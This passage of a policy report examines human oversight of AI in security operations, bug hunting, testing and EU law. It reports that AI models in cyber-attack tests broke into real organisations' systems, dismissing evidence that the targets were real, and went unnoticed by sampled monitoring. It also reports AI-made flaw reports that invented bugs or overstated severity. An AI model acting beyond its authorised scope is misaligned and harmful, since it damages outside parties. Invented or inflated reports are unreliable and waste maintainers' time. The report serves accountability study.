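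*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts that some decisions cannot wait for human approval, such as isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data. It argues that requiring approval for each of them would be only for show, and that organisations would soon drop the requirement. It recommends that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the software may take and within what limits. Every action inside those limits must be reversible "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate", and staff audit these actions afterwards. Any action outside the limits needs approval first, and if it cannot wait, the software may not take it.

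For the laptop in accounts, such a rule might read as follows.

- The software may isolate an office laptop that runs a command downloaded from an unknown address.
- It may isolate at most ten laptops an hour, and none that belong to the payments team on payday.
- An analyst reviews each isolation within 30 minutes and can reverse it with one click.
- The head of security operations owns the rule and must renew it every three months on the basis of its record.

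Under this rule, the software isolates the laptop at 14:03 without human approval. The head of security operations is responsible for the decision to allow such isolations, and the analyst is responsible for the review that follows. Neither has to claim to have made the decision at 14:03. The human is on the loop for this isolation, but a person made the rule that allowed it and can explain that rule.

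This answers the argument from speed for actions that stop an attack and that staff can undo, but it does not justify taking irreversible actions faster. Once the laptop is off the network, the attacker can no longer use it to reach other machines, so the company gains little by having software wipe its disk a minute later. Some cases are harder, such as ransomware spreading through a production server, where only a shutdown may stop the damage in time. For these too, a company can decide in advance which managers must be reachable at night and which servers it would rather risk losing than shut down needlessly.

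A pre-authorised rule keeps someone accountable only if its owner knows how it performs. A head of security who renews the rule without checking how many false isolations it has caused is in much the same position as an inspector who signs off images without opening them.

The rule also has to cover closing alerts. Official guidance and system designs concentrate on actions that change something, and closing an alert changes no computer. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gradually comes to trust its platform to suppress false positives, with no mention of anyone approving the suppressed alerts. An analyst can reopen a closed ticket, but nobody does so without a reason, and meanwhile the attacker stays in the network. Wrongly closing the 14:02 alert may therefore do more damage than wrongly isolating the laptop. Somebody senior should also own the rule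 for automatic closures, set the error rate that the organisation will accept, and pay for the sampling that tests it.

One head of security asked Thurner and colleagues, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?", and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security and the vendor as candidates. The Australian Signals Directorate says accountability should remain with "the human cyber defender". Its guidance uses "cyber defenders" to mean heads of security and other senior leaders responsible for strategy and risk. These leaders decide how many analysts to employ, which alerts the software may close and how many closures anyone checks, so they should answer for an attack that an analyst had 43 seconds to judge or never saw.

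## AI agents in vulnerability research and security testing

When a SOC's software makes a mistake, most of the harm is to the SOC's own organisation. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions by itself towards a goal. When agents search other people's software for flaws or practise breaking into computers, their mistakes often harm outsiders. In 2026, the people who maintain widely used free software had to assess a very large number of flaws that AI had reported. In the same year, at least two organisations did not know that an AI model had broken into their systems until the model's developer told them.

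### Invented flaws and the end of a bug bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost 30 years ago and still leads its development. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project began running a proper bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, in April 2019.

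Language models made it easy to write a vulnerability report that looked professional. In the presentation *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up. The curl team still had to read such reports and look for the function before rejecting them.

According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked only to some degree. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project blames the money for giving people "too strong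 incentives" to invent problems.

Stenberg did not object to AI itself. By January he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to reporting that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The team also ran AI code analysers itself. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg credits them with 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months.

### Accurate reports in unmanageable numbers

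By April 2026, reports of invented flaws had practically vanished. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, so many good AI-assisted reports had replaced them that the team was overloaded, and maintainers of other projects saw the same change. Stenberg thought better tools were the main reason.

In May, curl received more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. During one stretch in October it received about ten a day, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He estimates that each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. At three hours each, ten reports are a full day's work for about four people. In May, Stenberg was already working more than ever before, and his wife had told him she was worried.

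Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who found it. The project has no legal duty to fix flaws, because open-source software usually comes without guarantees. But its reputation depends on fixing them, and some of its developers have contracts to provide customers with secure releases.

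Since 26 October, the team has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them. It also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their agents wrote. Likewise, a signature on an AI-drafted report provides little assurance if the signer does not understand the report.

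### Forty-five reports, five vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a bug, or program defect, that an attacker can use to do harm. AI tools have become good at finding bugs but are less reliable at telling which ones are vulnerabilities.

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it initially gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access used it to scan curl for Stenberg's team and sent them a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

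curl later joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic. On 5 November the service sent an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last one would have replaced correct code with code containing the reported vulnerability, so a maintainer who approved it without checking would have made curl less secure.

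91% of the reports identified a real defect, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Labeling a defect a vulnerability delays the project's other work, because security reports take precedence.

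### Human validation at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses its models to search other open-source projects and pays six security firms to check the findings. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
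| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This rate isn't directly comparable with curl's 11%, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainers won't fix it because it affects code that an attacker can't normally reach. By roughly that standard, 91% of the findings sent to curl were valid. The firms also concentrated on high- and critical-severity findings, so their rate may not hold for less severe ones.

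In an earlier review of 198 reports, experts agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this figure impressive but incomplete, because it does not show how often the model flagged sound code. If the experts saw the model's rating before choosing their own, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate.

Human review limits the whole process. By 22 May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. They reviewed about 4,500 more over the next 164 days, or 27 a day. At that rate, the 31,590 that remained in November would take more than three years, even if the models found nothing new. (The later totals include other Claude models, so the comparison is approximate.)

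### Who pays for the checking

An outside firm had not checked 63% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report. Both can be true if Anthropic's own staff checked the rest, but according to the dashboard, these "may contain false positives". Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, and curl had signed up for Anthropic's scans. Maintainers who agree to receive unchecked findings have accepted the work of sorting them, whereas an unsolicited report forces that work on a project.

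If a report takes t hours to judge and a share p of the reports are vulnerabilities, maintainers spend

t ÷ p

hours for each vulnerability they confirm. At three hours per report and 11%, that is 27 hours. If the sender had correctly labelled 30 of curl's 36 ordinary bugs, only 15 reports would have needed urgent attention, and the figure would have fallen to nine hours.

The finder should therefore do all the checks that don't require inside knowledge of the project: reproduce the fault, confirm that the function exists, read the documentation and search for an earlier report of the same flaw. Reading the documentation would have eliminated three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May. Having to check each report also gives the finder a reason to send fewer, because without that duty a person can send a hundred in an afternoon and lose nothing if 99 are worthless.

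Finders cannot do all the checking, because maintainers know best how people use their software and which attacks it is meant to withstand. Under its policy, Anthropic generally defers to maintainers on severity. It also promises to label AI findings and to try to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports.

The best argument against waiting for full verification is that attackers have similar tools. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing software HAProxy, told colleagues that it was pointless to keep such flaws secret when somebody else could publish them the next day. Anthropic now waits up to 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. From January 2027, it aims to cut that to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or less if a fix appears sooner. This gives users earlier warning but leaves maintainers less time, and by November they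 had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Finders who set shorter deadlines therefore have more reason to send reports that are correct and ready to act on.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block attacks and give the model a fictional company to break into. Several developers hire a company called Irregular to build these simulations. In 2026 some of its simulations had a working internet connection that the developers did not know about, and models gained access to real organisations.

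| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An Anthropic model gains access to outside systems during a test, unnoticed |
| April | The earliest of three further Anthropic incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing old tests and halts all its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
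| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a similar incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents the company found. The owners of the systems involved had not agreed to any test. Anthropic's instructions incorrectly described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access. According to the company's September assessment, none of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

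Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that, in the test it discusses most fully, the model received the fictional company's name and the internal addresses of the target. The addresses indicated where to look but did not restrict the model to those locations. The fictional name matched a real internet domain, a match Irregular had missed in its background check. Irregular attributes the miss to "human oversight", here meaning a mistake.

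### Seven months without anyone noticing

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents as they happened, although single runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards.

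Random sampling is a poor way to find harmful runs, because they are so rare, as with wrongly closed alerts in a SOC. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Harmful runs are also hard to recognise. Irregular points out that ordinary security monitoring flags most of what a model does in a security test, because the model's task is to attack. Only someone who knows the permitted targets can tell a successful exercise from a real attack.

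Even the full review missed the January incident because the automated search overlooked a set of records. Anthropic found the incident while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Notification was quicker, but it still took three days, including a weekend, from identifying the incidents to contacting the victims. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation. It later reported that it had notified everyone affected. Until they were notified, the victims could not secure their systems or find out what the model had accessed.

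### Developer, contractor or configuration

Meta's spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" was to blame (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular told Semafor that the events involved no "sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Irregular later accepted that its engineers chose the name, and blamed most of the problems on internet access controls. It plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

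In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, though it promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind about the models, which had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also conceded that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

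US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) did not accept the contractor's role as a full explanation from Meta. In her letter of 7 August, she asked about Meta's own monitoring and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

The senator asked the right questions. Irregular controlled the network and the choice of name, so it is responsible for those mistakes. The developers decided to run models without safeguards, and they could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed. Anthropic also wrote the instructions and held the records. Each company seems to have assumed that the other had dealt with the danger, much like the programmers and the commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. Calling the problem a "misconfiguration" describes the machine but leaves out the different people whose jobs were to configure it and check it.

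Improving the models is worthwhile but does not transfer responsibility to them. One Anthropic model stopped when it identified its target as real. It usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the record of that run, so a developer can't rely on such restraint to replace a supervisor.

### Before the agent starts

Suppose a water company hires a contractor to test its customer website with an AI agent. One named person at the water company should authorise the run, but only after four matters are settled in writing.

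The first is scope. The document lists the systems the agent may touch, the actions it may take and the times it may run, and requires it to stop if it cannot reach its target. Anthropic now wants limits phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an order still applies if the network is misconfigured. Scope also matters when internet access is intentional. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had given it access.

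Next, somebody has to establish who owns each target. The water company can authorise an attack on its own website, but if another firm runs the payment page, only that firm can authorise an attack on the page. The contractor must repeat this check shortly before every run, because a domain name that was unregistered last month may now belong to a real business.

Someone who can stop the agent must also be on duty for as long as it runs, so a 34-hour run needs several people working in shifts. Each of them needs to see what the agent is doing, know the permitted targets and have authority to end the test without asking the client. Since an agent acts faster than anyone can read, software should block any action outside the scope and alert the person on duty. Anthropic has built such a system, and asks its partners to monitor every run and check the network settings before each one.

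Finally, the water company and the contractor agree who will notify an outsider if something goes wrong, and how soon. They need a phone number that somebody answers at weekends. The contractor should have to tell the water company immediately, even if it hasn't yet worked out who was at fault.

In a SOC, a manager can let software act first and have an analyst review the action later if staff can undo it, as with isolating a laptop. Later review does not work for access to somebody else's computers. The water company cannot approve that access afterwards because it never had the authority to permit it, and nobody can undo the reading of a stranger's data. Flaw reports pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If a finder sends 45 reports and then withdraws the bad ones, the maintainers have still lost the hours they spent on them.

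If the records exist, a later review can still establish what happened and who should be told. Anthropic was able to notify the victims of the January incident in August or September because it had kept the transcripts.

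## Legal duties and official guidance on human oversight

A water company and the contractor that tests its website can settle most of their duties by contract. In the European Union, the AI Act also sets requirements for human oversight that apply regardless of any contract, but only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many inspection and security tools are not high-risk under the Act or come under separate rules, so operators also depend on voluntary guidance and on older law about employers, negligence and defective products.

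### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a crack detector to a power station, the company is the provider and the station is the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows how the provider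 of a crack detector might make each one possible.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Hit rates for each type of crack, and the usual share of data flagged |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training recordings from which some correct flags are missing |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a mark means, and what the absence of one means |
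| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Ways to reject a flag, add a finding and open unflagged data |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop function that leaves the recording intact for manual reading |

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, students who read why a baggage screening aid makes mistakes detected no more threats than students who didn't. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, power and knowledge. It contains little about overseers who are exhausted or whose bonus depends on finishing quickly.

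The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd and compares them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule if legislators consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst harm.

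The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer and goes along with it adds almost no protection. Requiring two confirmations also loses some genuine matches, as prescreening does. Article 14 does not require a second person for any other kind of system, so the provider and the deployer decide how many people check a mammogram or a weld.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

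The deployer must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

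On a reasonable reading of the Act, an analyst with 43 seconds per alert lacks support, and an inspector who would lose their job for refusing to sign lacks authority. But the Act does not set a minimum time or amount of training, and it lets deployers organise their own staff. It also does not name a certificate that would prove competence, a question ASNT is still debating for inspectors.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed both in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

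Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A power station could therefore buy a detector in 2029 that the vendor first sold in 2026, and neither the station nor the vendor would have to comply with these articles. This gives vendors a reason not to improve an ageing model, in addition to the existing need to requalify a detector after retraining.

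The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. However, the Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify what "support" and "authority" mean in that article.

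### Which tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent conformity assessment under a law listed in Annex I. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III. These uses include use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

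| Tool | Relevant part of the Act | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening software | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Crack detector in a power station | Annex III (electricity supply) | Uncertain; from 2 December 2027 if it is a safety component |
| Baggage-screening software | Annex I, Section B (aviation security) | Not directly |
| SOC software | Usually none | Usually not |

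Breast-screening software is the clearest case because software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs an independent assessment. But the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for such software, including Article 14, where medical-device law already provides at least equivalent protection.

Whether the rules apply to the crack detector depends on whether it is a safety component. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules just by advertising a crack detector as a way to shorten outages.

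The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, even though the software's purpose is to save energy. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. According to the draft's general chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

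### Reactor inspection and the problem of misses

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists three conditions for a system to fall in the infrastructure category. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must help run one of the listed services, and a government must have designated the deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software is therefore outside the category at a plant without that designation. A nuclear plant's designation may raise further questions, because European law covers nuclear safety separately.

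A crack detector at a designated power station fits well with one of the draft's safety functions, which is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. But the examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission help page, exclude software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it. A reactor owner could argue that the crack detector should be excluded too, because leak detection and emergency cooling work independently of it.

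The draft's examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then "exists to enrich the decision-making process". In both cases the software informs a person who decides. The law firm Cuatrecasas nevertheless reads the draft as confirming that human involvement does not rule out high-risk classification and that only the intended purpose matters.

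Another excluded system warns grid controllers of likely outages. The AI Act Service Desk reasons that a wrong warning would not cause an outage, but that reasoning covers only false alarms. A controller who relies on the warnings could be unprepared for an outage the software failed to predict. The draft's own chapter on regulated products counts false negatives as malfunctions.

If missed cracks count in the same way, there is a strong case for calling a reactor's crack detector high-risk where analysts read only the data it flags. The case is weaker where analysts read all the data and the software is a second reader, since its failure would leave the plant no worse off than without it. Classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies, but a plant that gives a low-risk tool a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then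 disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A plant that bought a second reader and then let analysts skip the unflagged data could take on the provider's duties in this way.

Article 6(3) gives vendors another way to avoid high-risk classification. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment and does not materially influence the decision. A vendor could argue that prescreening is preparatory if the software only sorts recordings by date, but software that decides which images an inspector never opens has already made part of the assessment. According to McCann FitzGerald, the exemption will have little practical relevance for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than a narrow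 supporting task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and still register the system.

### Why most SOC tools are outside the Act's oversight rules

Annex III does not list ordinary corporate network security. At a water or electricity company, SOC software could in principle be a safety component, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended "solely" for cyber security. The AI Act Service Desk applies this exclusion to software that monitors a grid operator's networks and alerts security staff. It adds that the software works independently of the systems controlling the physical grid.

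An agent that can disconnect a pump controller is harder to exclude from the category of safety components. Its purpose may still be cyber security, but a false alarm could stop the pump and cause physical harm. The European Commission also notes that recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product such as a medical device, a cyber-security component can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

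### Baggage screening under aviation law

Aviation security law is listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems under the laws in that section, and Articles 14 and 26 do not. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new rules on airport security equipment. Under the Omnibus, this obligation has applied since July 2026, but it does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

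The 2023 regulation that permits alarm-only viewing is older than the AI Act, so the Commission did not have to consider Article 14 when writing it. Alarm-only viewing is hard to reconcile with that article, which calls for overseers who can override the output in any particular situation. A clearance is also an output, and a screener cannot override it without seeing the bag's image. In future rules, the Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account, which is a weaker duty than having to meet them. If it applied them strictly, airports would have to let somebody question clearances, perhaps by viewing a sample of cleared bags.

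Under the Omnibus, member states may now let providers test such systems in real conditions to see whether they would meet the Act's requirements. A government could use a test like this to measure how often screeners find threats in images that the software has cleared.

### Official guidance for operational technology

Plant operators also have voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the joint work of nine agencies from seven countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the British and German cyber-security agencies.

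The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the protection of people and property from the equipment, but they do not specify which humans. They ask each operator to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users in advance, to prevent confusion about them after an accident. They also want commitment from senior leadership, including the chief executive.

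The guidance distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts. It says staff should put an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When AI directly influences control, problems can grow before an operator notices them, so the agencies want a person to have to step in under certain conditions, such as when a safety threshold is reached or a sensor conflicts. They advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

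Fail-safes must allow the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should set in advance the level of AI performance below which this happens, and should cover AI failure in the plant's safety and emergency procedures. Vendor contracts should give the operator control over switching AI features on and off, and vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

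CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear. They also suggest asking for explanations of the AI's decisions, but say it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for operational technology.

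The agencies ask operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, but they overlook false negatives in their own example. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. A generator that fails without warning is surely the greater danger, but none of the three measures of success, which concern downtime, cost and overall effectiveness, directly counts missed failures.

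### A recommended set-point in a water plant

Suppose a water plant disinfects drinking water with chlorine. A controller holds the chlorine at a set-point, or target value, of 0.8 milligrams per litre. The water spends 25 minutes in a contact tank. The plant multiplies concentration by contact time to judge whether disinfection is sufficient, and its rules require a result of at least 15:

0.8 × 25 = 20

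An AI system recommends lowering the set-point to 0.65, which would save chemicals and improve the taste. At the current flow, this would give a result of 16.25, which is still sufficient. An operator following the guidance might handle the recommendation as follows.

1. The AI works on data that the plant sends out of its control network, and it cannot change the controller. Its recommendation arrives as an ordinary change request.
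2. The operator tests a water sample by hand and finds 0.8 milligrams, so the online sensor is accurate.
3. The shift log records that a neighbouring plant will close for repairs at 22:00, which will raise the flow by 25%. The water will then spend only 20 minutes in the tank. At 0.65 the result would be 13, which is too low, while at 0.8 it would be 16.
4. The operator rejects the change and records the reason. An engineer later arranges for the AI to receive planned changes in flow.

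The operator could catch the mistake because the shift log contained information the AI did not have. Studying the AI's explanation would not have been enough, since its calculation was correct for the data it had.

The plant also needs a fail-safe in case nobody reads the log one night. A fixed lower limit of 0.6, which is exactly sufficient at normal flow, would have allowed the change. A low-chlorine alarm would not have sounded either, because the concentration would have matched the new set-point. The fail-safe has to calculate disinfection from the actual flow and return the set-point to 0.8 if the result is too low. It should run on the conventional controller so it still works if the AI fails.

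If the operator had approved the change at 21:00, the problem would have appeared an hour later, perhaps during someone else's shift. CISA and its partners want logs to identify the AI separately from human users. With such a log, an investigator could see that the AI proposed the number, that the operator approved it, and that the plant had never connected the AI to the flow plan, which was the plant's decision rather than the duty operator's.

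### Employers and professional negligence

The AI Act provides for fines but does not determine who compensates an injured person, which depends mostly on older law. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must ensure the safety and health of their workers in every aspect related to the work. Employers keep this duty even when they hire outside specialists, and even though workers have safety obligations of their own. If AI misses a crack in a steam pipe and the pipe later scalds a technician, the employer cannot pass the duty to the software or its vendor. Member states may make an exception for unusual and unforeseeable events, but a missed crack is hard to call unforeseeable if qualification tests had already measured how often the software misses cracks.

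In many legal systems, employers must also pay for harm their staff cause through negligence at work. An injured person therefore usually claims against the company instead of the inspector, though the inspector may still face professional discipline or prosecution.

Negligence generally means failing to take reasonable care. Under the English *Bolam* test of 1957, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts as proper. An inspector who skips unflagged data under a qualified procedure would therefore have a good defence. But in *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords held that the accepted practice must also withstand logical analysis. An American court took a similar view in *T.J. Hooper* (1932), holding the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios that could have received storm warnings, although few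 tugs carried them. By the same reasoning, a whole industry could be wrong to leave unflagged data unread, or wrong to ignore a good detector.

A case about cervical smears is closer to inspection work. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), the English Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence over smears that screeners had reported as negative although the slides showed abnormalities. Screeners were supposed to report a negative result only if they were absolutely confident in it. An expert who has not looked at the data cannot be that confident, which is another reason for inspection reports to state which data the analyst read.

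The injured person must also show that care would have prevented the harm. If the software had hidden the image, more care by the inspector would not have prevented the harm, so the claim would have to be about the choice of procedure. The record may also encourage experts to follow the machine, because overriding a correct alarm leaves clear evidence of a personal mistake, whereas accepting a false clearance can be blamed partly on an approved system.

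### The revised Product Liability Directive

A person harmed by defective software may also be able to claim against its manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

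A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One missed knife does not prove that baggage software is defective, because even approved software misses some. Proof would require more, such as evidence that the detection rate was below the approved standard after an update. Outsiders could hardly get such evidence alone, so courts can order manufacturers to disclose it and may presume a defect if a manufacturer refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

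If a defect in screening software and a careless screener both contribute to a passenger's injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the passenger for the full damage, though it may be able to recover part of the money from others. The manufacturer also remains responsible for updates it controls. A customer that substantially modifies the software without the manufacturer's involvement, such as by retraining it, can become liable as a manufacturer.

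The directive does little for most companies that buy these tools, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. A company whose SOC software missed an intrusion has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions cover it. Under the Paris Convention, which applies in Sweden, a nuclear plant's operator is liable even without fault, and victims generally cannot claim against its suppliers.

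Claims against deployers are harder. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. An injured person therefore still has to prove a deployer's negligence under national law, and often only the deployer holds the evidence needed.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight protects people. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Requiring oversight anyway, he argues, makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify introducing a doubtful algorithm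 by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green argues that an agency should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review and approve that justification. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the human.

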